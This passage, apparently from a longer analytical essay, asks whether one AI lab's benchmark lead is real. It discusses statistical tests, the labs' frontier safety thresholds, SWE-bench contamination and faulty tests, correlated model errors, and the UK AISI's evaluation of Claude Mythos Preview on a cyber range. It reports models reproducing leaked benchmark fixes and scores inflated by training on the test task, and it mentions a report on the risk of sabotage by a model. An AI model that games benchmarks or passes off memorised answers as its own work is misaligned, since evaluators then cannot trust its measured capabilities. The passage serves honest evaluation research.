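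Rerunning the regression on current models would require their training compute, which the leading closed developers don't publish. Outsiders would have to estimate it, and any error would distort the estimated developer effect. If an estimate for Lab A were too low by a factor of 4.2, Lab A would appear to have an efficiency advantage worth its whole 12-point lead, even if it were no more efficient than other labs. Errors of that size are plausible. Epoch AI puts the training compute of OpenAI's o1 at about ten times that of DeepSeek-R1, but describes the o1 figure as a speculative guess.

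A few large models can also sway the results. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* argued that the post's high estimate came mainly from Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which many people regard as inefficient for their size. Epoch AI also considers Grok 3 and Grok 4 probably inefficient. If a developer has only two or three models in the data, one expensive model that performs below expectations can make the developer look inefficient overall.

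Newer estimates don't fill the gap. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing capacity of five frontier developers. These totals cover research, training and serving customers, so they don't give the compute behind any one model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports algorithmic progress of about 3.2-fold a year, based on falling prices for a fixed level of performance on GPQA Diamond. This is close to the roughly 3.4-fold a year implied by the 7.5-fold gain in shared progress, but it describes the field as a whole. Ho and colleagues found that capability at a fixed training budget rose by anywhere from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, so even the shared term is uncertain.

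An evaluator can still assess Lab A's result without the missing compute figures by calculating expected scores from general capability, then averaging the residuals of each lab's models on the benchmark. Each lab's average estimates the developer-by-benchmark term, and the spread around it shows how far individual models depart from that average. With two or three models per lab, both estimates will be rough, so the evaluator should report how they change when each model is left out.

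## When have several developers reached the same threshold?

If Lab A simply reached 62% early, new models from Labs B, C and D should reach the same level within months. To check this, an evaluator has to decide before the new scores come out what counts as reaching it. Otherwise the evaluator could easily lower the threshold to 58% for a rival that just misses.

### Why a threshold works better than a ranking

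A ranking always has a leader, even when the scores are nearly equal. If all four labs scored between 90% and 91%, a couple of tasks could change which one came first. A lab can also fall from first to fourth without its model getting any worse.

Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models led the ECI, each for a median of about seven weeks. These figures show both problems. Epoch AI counts any rise in the best estimate as a change of leader, even if the rise is well within the margin of error. It notes that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only significant changes.

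Many of these changes also replaced one OpenAI model with another. OpenAI led for more than six months from September 2024, with o1-mini in front for 96 days and o1 for the next 98. In 2025, four OpenAI models in a row led from 16 April until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November.

With a threshold, an evaluator can instead ask how many developers have reached a given level, and the answer doesn't depend on who is first. The evaluator has to fix five things in advance:

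- Tasks: every lab's model takes the same 200 tasks, or fresh ones of matched difficulty.
- Harness: every model runs in the same software, or each runs in both a common harness and its own lab's.
- Budget: every model gets the same limit on tokens and attempts. On OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, Epoch AI lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 36% without extended thinking and 78% with 32,000 tokens for it. With a threshold of 50%, Anthropic's result would depend on the setting.
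- Reliability: the rule states whether a model has to solve a task on a single attempt or only once in ten, and how confident the evaluator must be that its true success rate is high enough.
- Number of developers: "several" might mean three of the four labs.

Suppose the threshold is a true success rate of 55%, and the evaluator wants 95% confidence. Lab A's 62% on 200 tasks implies a rate of at least 56%, so Lab A has reached the threshold. Lab C's 49% implies a rate of at most 54.8%, so it hasn't. For Labs B and D, the upper limits are about 56% and 57%, so they may or may not have reached it. The number of labs that have reached the threshold is therefore one, two or three, whereas a simple count would give only one.

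A threshold of 62% would be a poor choice. We couldn't be confident that even Lab A meets it, and because Lab A's score probably includes some luck, an equally capable rival would need similar luck to reach it.

The result can depend heavily on the required confidence, as Epoch AI's mid-2026 table shows for an ECI of 155:

| Developer | First model to score 155 | First model with its whole interval above 155 |
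|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February 2026 | None |
| Meta | None (Muse Spark scored 154.6) | None |

By the best estimates, three developers reached 155 within two weeks of each other. Under the stricter rule, only two had reached it by mid-June, three months apart. Both rules are reasonable, but an evaluator who chose between them after seeing the table could support either conclusion.

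In an earlier table, Epoch AI put Meta's Muse Spark at 155.1, which would make Meta the fourth developer to reach the threshold. But Epoch AI re-estimates every model when it adds new scores, so a model can cross a threshold on the index without being retested. A threshold on a fixed set of tasks avoids this problem.

### "No significant difference" does not mean equal

Suppose Lab B releases a new model that scores 60%. The 2-point gap to Lab A is far from statistically significant (p ≈ 0.68), but that doesn't show that Lab B has caught up.

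On a small enough benchmark, almost any two labs' models would be "not significantly different". If one model solved 14 of 20 tasks and another solved 9, the gap would be 25 points, but the usual significance test would still give a p-value of about 0.1. If that result counted as showing that the labs are equal, equality would be easier to show with less data.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator chooses the largest gap that wouldn't matter, say 5 points, and then has to rule out anything larger in either direction. In practice, this means checking whether the 90% interval for the gap lies entirely between −5 and +5. (The interval is 90% because the test allows a 5% chance of error at each end.)

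The standard error of the gap between 62% and 60% is about 4.9 points, so its 90% interval runs from about −6 to +10. The test fails because Lab A could be as much as 10 points ahead. If the only concern is whether Lab B has caught up, the −6 doesn't matter, since it would put Lab B ahead, but the test still fails because of the +10.

For a gap *d* and a margin δ, the number of tasks needed is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645}{\delta-|d|}\right)^2\big[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\big]$$

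If *d* is 2 points and δ is 5, the comparison would need about 1,430 tasks at the same scores. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, pairing them reduces this to about 715.

Even 1,430 tasks are too few to plan on, because that figure assumes the measured gap will be exactly 2 points. If the true gap is 2 points, the measured gap will be larger about half the time, and the test will then fail. An 80% chance of passing requires about 3,270 tasks, or about 1,630 with pairing. Few benchmarks are that large, so evaluators will often have to accept a wider margin or report that they can't tell.

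The margin should reflect a difference that matters for the decision. On the invented benchmark with a slope of 2, a margin of 5 points corresponds to a little over two months of progress at the frontier's pace. Someone forecasting next year's capabilities could probably ignore that difference, but it would matter to a developer deciding whether to delay a release for six weeks.

### How far open models trail

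Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models trail the closed frontier by four months depends on a test of this kind. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI compared the best open model with earlier frontier models. It counted the open model as having caught up with an earlier model once the earlier model was no longer significantly better, meaning that the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data.

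This rule is lenient, and noisier scores would make the lag look shorter. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag grew from four months to six.

The average gap in capability was 8 ECI points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. That is closer to the six-month figure than to the four-month one.

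Both figures may still be too low. Open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers optimise more aggressively for public tests. Closed labs also don't always release their most capable models, so the true frontier may be further ahead than the index shows.

### Lags, and developers nobody has tested

A developer's lag is how long after the first developer it reached a threshold. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, scored above 80% on OTIS Mock AIME. xAI's Grok 4, released that July, scored 84%, so xAI's lag was 12 weeks.

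Other developers' results are less clear. Epoch AI's data has no score on this test for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's best model, so Google may have reached 80% even though a smaller Google model scored 73%.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 78% in September 2025 with a budget of 32,000 thinking tokens. An older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, improved from 53% to 58% when its budget doubled from 32,000 to 64,000. If Sonnet 4.5 had gained a similar amount, Anthropic would have passed 80% too. The data show two developers above 80%, but it would be a mistake to report that only two had reached that level.

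Statisticians call a lag censored when they know only that it is longer than some value. Suppose Lab B reaches Lab A's level after three months, Lab C reaches it after five, and Lab D still hasn't reached it after nine. The two known lags average four months, but Lab D's lag is at least nine, so the true average is at least 5.7 months. Leaving out the labs that haven't arrived makes rivals look faster than they are, and the error is greatest soon after a breakthrough, when only the quickest have had time to follow. The median is safer here because it is five months however long Lab D takes.

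The measured lag between labs can also be wrong because the public usually sees when a model was released, not when the lab first had the capability. If Lab B's March model scored 54% and its September model scored 66%, Lab B may have passed 60% internally at any time between the two releases. The gap between two labs' release dates therefore partly reflects how long each lab holds its models back.

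The last complication is who did the testing. ARC-AGI-1 is an older ARC Prize benchmark in which a solver works out the rule behind a few example grids. ARC Prize has verified scores of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, and 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July. OpenAI reported 98.5% for GPT-6 Astra when it launched the model in September. At a threshold of 95%, two developers have passed with verified scores and a third with a self-reported one. These scores are good evidence that the leading developers have reached similar levels on this test. They don't show exactly how long after one developer the others reached 95%, because an earlier model from any of the three might have passed it first.

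### Developers' own safety thresholds

AI developers also set their own capability thresholds, and reaching one is supposed to trigger stronger safeguards. These thresholds differ too much to tell how many developers have reached the same level by counting those that have announced crossing one.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of risk it tracks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate thresholds for helping people make known kinds of chemical and biological weapons (CB-1 in Anthropic's other documents) and for helping them develop new ones (CB-2). Google DeepMind's equivalents are its critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

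| Threshold | What a model at this level can do | The developer's position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out a novel attack on well-defended targets from a high-level goal | GPT-6 Astra reached it, September 2026 |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Safeguards in force since May 2025 as a precaution |
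| Anthropic, CB-2 | Stand in for the scarce experts that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon | Claude Mythos 5 did not reach it, June 2026 |

OpenAI's High level for biology is fairly close to CB-1, since both concern help for novices with known threats. The two companies' cyber security levels can't be compared, because Anthropic's policy covers the two weapons thresholds, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but has no separate threshold for cyber attacks. When OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical, Anthropic had no equivalent threshold for a Claude model to reach, however good that model was at hacking. A count of announcements would therefore give one developer at that level even if three had reached it.

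The definitions also leave a lot to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, raises concerns about the thresholds, especially the one for cyber. Words like "many" and "hardened" in the Critical definition aren't tied to a number of systems or a success rate, so two careful evaluators could test the same model and disagree about whether it had reached the threshold.

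Counting is also harder when a developer classifies a model as a precaution. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3 Codex as High for cyber without having established that it was at that level. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was at Critical, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the evidence as preliminary. OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model on 1 September. The first warning and the final decision can therefore be weeks apart, even for a single model.

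OpenAI announced a crossing it wasn't sure of, but Anthropic made the opposite decision under similar uncertainty. Five days after GPT-5.3 Codex came out, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It then published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although its policy required one only for models that had crossed the threshold.

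Habits like these can make one lab appear to lag behind another that is no more capable. Suppose two equally capable labs can each measure their models only to within a range 8 ECI points wide. One announces a crossing when the top of its range reaches the threshold, and the other waits until the bottom of its range does. If both improve by 14 points a year, their announcements will come about seven months apart.

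The thresholds also change. Anthropic revised its definition for new weapons in May 2026 and its definition for automated research in both April and July. The July version clarifies that AI could speed up research dramatically without crossing the threshold, if other factors slowed progress by as much. OpenAI has two frameworks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with legal duties such as those in the EU's AI Act, notes that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently.

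A better way to count the developers that have reached a threshold is to turn the capability that one of these definitions describes into tasks and run every lab's model on them. The announcements are still useful evidence about how worried each developer is.

### Rules that depend on what rivals can do

For Anthropic and OpenAI, whether a capability is peculiar to one lab also affects their own obligations. Anthropic's current policy, in force since July 2026, has three commitments that depend on competitors:

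- If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has one, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
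- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" here refers only to the threshold for automated research, which a model meets if it could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at up to five times the cost. A model also meets it if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. A lead in cyber attacks or biology alone wouldn't trigger the commitments to delay.

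Neither of Anthropic's commitments to delay applies if a careless rival is about to build a highly capable model, because Anthropic is then not clearly in the lead and its competitors don't all have strong safeguards. Under its policy, Anthropic would also strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

Suppose Anthropic's next model passes the research threshold. If the result is an outlier, Anthropic has promised to hold back until it can argue that the risk is contained. If rivals are a few months behind, that promise may not apply. The policy doesn't define "soon" or "a significant lead" in months, and Anthropic acknowledges there that it will often lack the information to know which case applies. The commitment requires clear evidence of a lead, so uncertainty makes a delay less likely. The record of leads on the ECI suggests that such evidence might be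 hard to find, although a lead in automated research could last longer than a lead on a general index.

By contrast, OpenAI said in the April 2025 announcement of its framework that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

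OpenAI's clause is triggered by a release, which outsiders can see, whereas Anthropic has to forecast what rivals will soon build. But a single careless rival is enough to trigger OpenAI's clause. The clause may change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the whole framework.

The case for such clauses is that one developer can't control the total risk. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research at the frontier. It acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet. On this view, a safeguard does much less good when a user can get the same dangerous help from a rival's model.

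Critics object that these clauses loosen a commitment when competitors make it hard to keep, which is when it matters most. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund recall that the older policy set out the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable at each level, and committed Anthropic to pause if it didn't have them. That promise didn't depend on what rivals did. Defenders of the change reply that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and had warned that it might do so if others didn't make similar commitments. Critics answer that Anthropic could have written that condition into the promise from the start.

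Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew similar criticism when it appeared. If every lab had such a clause, a single weak release could let all the others lower their safeguards. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival limits how far it can lower its own, but the promise would require little if the rival's safeguards were very weak.

Both companies would also judge for themselves whether they could use this excuse. A lab under commercial pressure has a reason to see a shared level where a neutral evaluator would see an outlier. Anthropic's policy includes some protection. If the company relies on the argument that rivals pose the same risk, it must publish a comparison of its models' capabilities and safeguards with theirs. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company must both approve. An equivalence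 test by an outside evaluator would be a stronger check, because failing to find a significant difference would no longer be enough to show that a rival had caught up.

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that catches up with the leader can face extra obligations, and a competitor's weaker safeguards don't reduce its obligations. The Act places the extra obligations on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. A model can fall into that category by matching or exceeding the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act also presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

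## Is agreement among developers independent evidence?

Suppose that by next spring, new models from Labs B, C and D have joined Lab A's in scoring above 60% on the 200 tasks. The four results may not be independent evidence of a shared capability level, because they could have a common cause. The labs may have trained on the same leaked tasks, similar purchased practice data or one another's outputs. The benchmark's scoring could also be wrong in the same way for all four models.

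Agreement among labs is weaker evidence when their results could share a cause, such as leaked test tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that none of four labs has the capability and there is a 10% chance that the tasks leaked to all of them. A lab that trained on leaked tasks passes 90% of the time, and any other lab passes by luck 5% of the time. Lab A then has a 13.5% chance of passing. If the labs' results were independent, all four would pass about once in 3,000 cases. Because they share the leak, the chance is 6.6%, so going from one lab to four only about halves the risk of wrongly concluding that the labs have the capability.

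### Leaked fixes and faulty tests on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified had both leaked answers and faulty scoring. Its tasks come from SWE-bench, which was released in 2023. Each task is built from a bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects and the fix that the project adopted. The model sees the report or request and the old code, but not the tests that grade its work. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

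Developers soon routinely reported SWE-bench Verified scores when they released models. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, when OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and stopped reporting its own scores. The audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), covers 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task.

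They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description, so a working fix that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

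The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, and OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. That percentage amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved everything else would score 83.6%, less than 3 points above the record. Leading models may therefore have bunched near 80% partly because they all failed the same faulty tests.

OpenAI first noticed signs of leaked answers in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks, worth 6.2 points, that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task needed a parameter called `edit_only` that its description didn't explicitly require, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1.

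To check whether other developers' models had also been exposed to the tasks, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, along with its own GPT-5.2-Chat, on every task. GPT-5 had the official fix and up to 15 turns to elicit what the other model had memorized. One judge model rated how much new detail each answer contained, and another checked the strongest cases to see whether GPT-5 had revealed too much.

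All three models had been trained on at least some of the material. Given a fragment of one task's description, GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function for another task and quoted a code comment verbatim. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, reproduced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers.

These examples show that three developers' models were exposed, but not how much this affected their scores, because OpenAI published no contamination rate. The models could also have learned the fixes from the projects' public code without seeing the benchmark, which would still inflate their scores.

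OpenAI competes with the other two developers, and it used its own models to select the tasks and question its rivals' models. But it reported the problem in its own models too, which makes the audit look less self-serving. Epoch AI, which doesn't develop frontier models, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### The replacement also had faulty tests

In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported a second audit in July 2026. By then, frontier models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 suspect tasks. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of them broken, and software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the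 benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least about 75 broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests too lax to catch an incomplete fix, but by either count there are too few of these to account for all 75, so the model must also have passed some tasks with overly strict tests or poor instructions. It may have guessed the missing details from the surrounding code, or remembered them. In its February check, OpenAI found signs of exposure to SWE-bench Pro, though rarer and milder than for SWE-bench Verified.

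### The effective number of results

A simple formula shows how much a common cause reduces the value of agreement. Treat each developer's score as the level its model would reach on an ideal test of the skill, plus an error with variance σ². If any two developers' errors have a correlation of *r*, the average error of *n* developers has the variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1+(n-1)r\big]$$

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives this by adding up *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances. With independent errors, the variance would be σ²/*n*. The number of independent results that would give the same precision is therefore

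$$n_{eff}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

This is the same correction that earlier reduced 200 grouped tasks to about 91, applied here to developers instead of tasks. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) traces it to work by Kish in 1965.

If the errors in four developers' scores have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, the scores count as 4/(1 + 3 × 0.6), or about 1.4 independent results. If each score had a typical error of 8 points, averaging the four would reduce it to 6.7 points, compared with 4 if the errors were independent. Adding more developers would hardly help, since even a hundred would count as fewer than 1.7 independent results.

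The effective number measures the strength of the evidence, not how many developers have the capability. If all four models can do the tasks, four labs have the capability, even if their results count as only 1.4 independent results.

### Why the correlation is hard to estimate

Nobody can observe the errors directly, because there is no ideal test to compare the scores with. The correlation between two models' successes is a poor substitute, because it will be high whenever some tasks are harder than others. Two very accurate models will also agree on most tasks because both are right.

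Researchers therefore look at wrong answers. There are many ways to be wrong, so two models that keep choosing the same wrong answer probably have something in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a Stanford benchmark collection, and 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on HELM, compared with 33% expected from random choices, and 42% of the time on the leaderboard, compared with 13%.

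More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. According to the regression by Kim and colleagues, two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the HELM questions they both missed. Coming from the same company would add only about 2 percentage points.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from a measure that corrects for accuracy:

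$$\kappa=\frac{c_{obs}-c_{exp}}{1-c_{exp}}$$

Here c_obs is how often two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is how often that would happen by chance. Two models that are each 90% accurate would match on 82% of questions by chance. If they matched on 91%, κ would be 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting different wrong answers as disagreements and using the probability each model gave to every option.

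"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" measures how similar the mistakes of 130 open models are on two benchmarks. It sorts the models into five groups by accuracy and compares each model only with models from other developers in its group. The more capable models made more similar mistakes. Leaving out comparisons between models from the same developer was meant to exclude the effects of distillation, but it can't exclude cases where one developer trained a model on another developer's outputs.

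A 60% agreement rate on wrong answers isn't a correlation of 0.6, and no simple formula converts one into the other. Models can also agree because a wrong option looks plausible. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, by checking how often the other models' wrong answers coincide on the same question. The correction may remove too much. If every lab had trained on the same mistaken web page, the other models would make the same mistake, and the correction would attribute the agreement to the option's plausibility instead of the shared training data.

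Wrong answers also do little to help detect leaked answers, because models that have memorised the answers give the same correct ones. Success on tasks that are nearly impossible without inside knowledge, like the 31 that GPT-5.2 solved, is better evidence of a leak.

Some newer studies report correlations directly:

| Study | Models | Correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Ten judges built from five open models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
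| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Spiro | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro as forecasters | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | Small models making rough numerical estimates | 0.59 | 1.65 for 30 models |

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. The three frontier models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Among six frontier models, the correlation between errors barely changed after allowing for how hard the open models found each item, so shared difficulty doesn't seem to explain the shared errors. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons, treating every vote as independent produced a statistically significant difference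 that disappeared when each item counted once.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, which probably overstates what the labs have in common. The models forecast 568 events that had already been decided, and Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). Every model's error therefore includes the same outcome, so even three forecasters who always gave unrelated answers close to 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors. Leaks don't seem to explain the figure, since it was 0.78 without the questions most likely to have leaked.

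A faulty answer key can also make models appear to share errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this and found possible answer-key errors in 5.5% of its items. Removing those items changed the models' average error per item by only 5.3%, so the key wasn't the main cause of the shared errors.

Some pairs of leading models have had nearly unrelated errors. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored how far models' responses deviated on 62 tasks. The scores of Claude and Gemini, the two best performers, had a correlation of only 0.12 (95% confidence interval about −0.13 to 0.36). The other models had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another.

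None of these studies measured errors in benchmark scores, so their correlations are only a rough guide to the right *r* for Labs A to D. An evaluator should try several values. Four labs count as 2.5 independent results if *r* is 0.2, but as 1.1 if *r* is 0.9.

### Models built from other models

Sometimes two results are near-duplicates because the models share a base model. Hardy and colleagues call this "pseudo-replication" and point out that many leaderboard entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Counting them separately makes the evidence look more precise than it is. If Lab C built its model by adapting Lab B's open model, the two results shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

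Models from different developers can be related without the developers saying so publicly. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, chose the same answer on 99.87% of the roughly 3,100 questions both got wrong, differing on about four. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models, and anyone counting developers by name would have counted both.

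### Practice without leaked answers

Developers can also all raise their scores by preparing for the same kind of test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025; first circulated in 2024) compared 56 base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems. With equal training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones.

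Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to about half a point, too small to be statistically significant. The older models gained much more from this training, presumably because the newer ones had already had plenty of similar practice.

Two further experiments supported this explanation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recreated gaps of 9 and 22 points by giving the practice data to only some of the older models, then removed the gaps by training all the models on it. They also tried two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, which score a model by the probability it assigns to each possible answer. The newer models had no advantage on these until the researchers listed the options as in MMLU. The questions were the same, so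 the advantage probably came from being better at multiple choice rather than from memorised answers.

Developers can raise benchmark scores without writing any practice questions, by choosing training data that resembles the benchmark. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that rates web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and uses the ratings to choose training data. If several labs chose data this way for the same well-known benchmarks, their scores would rise together. It would be easy to mistake that rise for a shared advance in knowledge, as it was when many developers' newer models improved on MMLU.

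The adjustment became the train-before-test method described earlier. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* replaces the practice data with reinforcement learning at test time. After this training, GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, ranked models much more consistently.

### Common causes of real capability

Developers' results can share a cause and still reflect real capability. If Labs B, C and D reached 62% because they adopted a published training method or bought more chips, their results aren't independent, but their models can do the tasks. Shared causes like these would also raise the labs' scores on tasks nobody has seen, which distinguishes them from causes that raise only the benchmark score.

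| Common cause | What the labs have gained | Likely result on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | Little beyond the answers | Scores fall for every lab that saw them |
| Faulty scoring | Possibly nothing | Scores change when someone replaces the scorer |
| Similar practice data | A real but perhaps narrow skill | Scores hold in the same format and may fall in another |
| A rival's outputs | The skill, or just the answers | Scores hold only if the model learned the skill |
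| Published methods or more compute | A broader capability | Scores mostly hold |

Training compute is a shared cause of real capability across developers. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, which excluded reasoning models, compute accounted for most of the rise in MMLU-Pro scores from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. An evaluator who dismissed every correlated result could miss real progress that developers have in common. For a regulator counting how many labs can carry out a dangerous task, it doesn't matter whether the labs developed that ability independently.

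### Tests that can separate the causes

Private tasks are the most direct protection against leaks. OpenAI suggests having experts write original tasks in private, as they did for its own benchmark, GDPval. For published tasks, it suggests passwords and "canary strings", which are marker texts that let developers filter a benchmark out of their training data. An organisation that doesn't compete with the labs would be a better holder of the private tasks. Even when tasks are private, models can still benefit from practice on similar ones.

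Tasks rule out memorised answers only if they are newer than all four labs' training data. If Lab D's data end six months after Lab A's, a task written in between could favour Lab D. For tasks based on real software, the fix has to be new as well.

Altered versions of known tasks can show how much a score depends on familiarity. They may also be harder, so the evaluator needs a comparison model that can't have seen the originals. Suppose all four labs' models fall from about 61% to 46% on altered tasks, while a model that predates the benchmark falls from 30% to 27%. On the log-odds scale, the labs' models drop by 0.61 and the older model by 0.15. Most of the labs' drop would then probably come from losing the advantage of familiarity with the originals.

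Using a different evaluator helps less if it reuses the same tasks and tests. The non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reproduced OpenAI's reported GPT-5.4 results on SWE-bench Pro to validate its own set-up (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). That is good evidence that OpenAI reported its score correctly. But both organisations used a benchmark that OpenAI later judged about 30% broken, so their agreement couldn't reveal the faulty tests. An evaluator with its own tasks and grading method would provide a more independent check. If all four labs passed that check too, a fault in the original tests could no longer explain their agreement, though practice on that type of task still might.

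## How did the question turn out for cyber capability in 2026?

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, got a result much like Lab A's. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16.

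Some of the usual explanations for an outlier didn't apply, because an independent evaluator ran the test and gave Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ten attempts each, with the same limit of 100 million tokens. But all nine models in the comparison came from Anthropic or OpenAI, so it didn't show how far behind other developers such as Google were. Mythos Preview also failed to finish AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which centres on systems that run industrial equipment.

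AISI thought other models with these capabilities would likely follow. The business secretary, Liz Kendall, was more definite in an open letter on 15 April. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* reports her argument that AI's growing impact on cyber security wasn't confined to one company, because OpenAI had just announced an expansion of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. She turned out to be right, but an announcement about access to a model is weak evidence of how well it would do on AISI's range.

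### OpenAI matches the result

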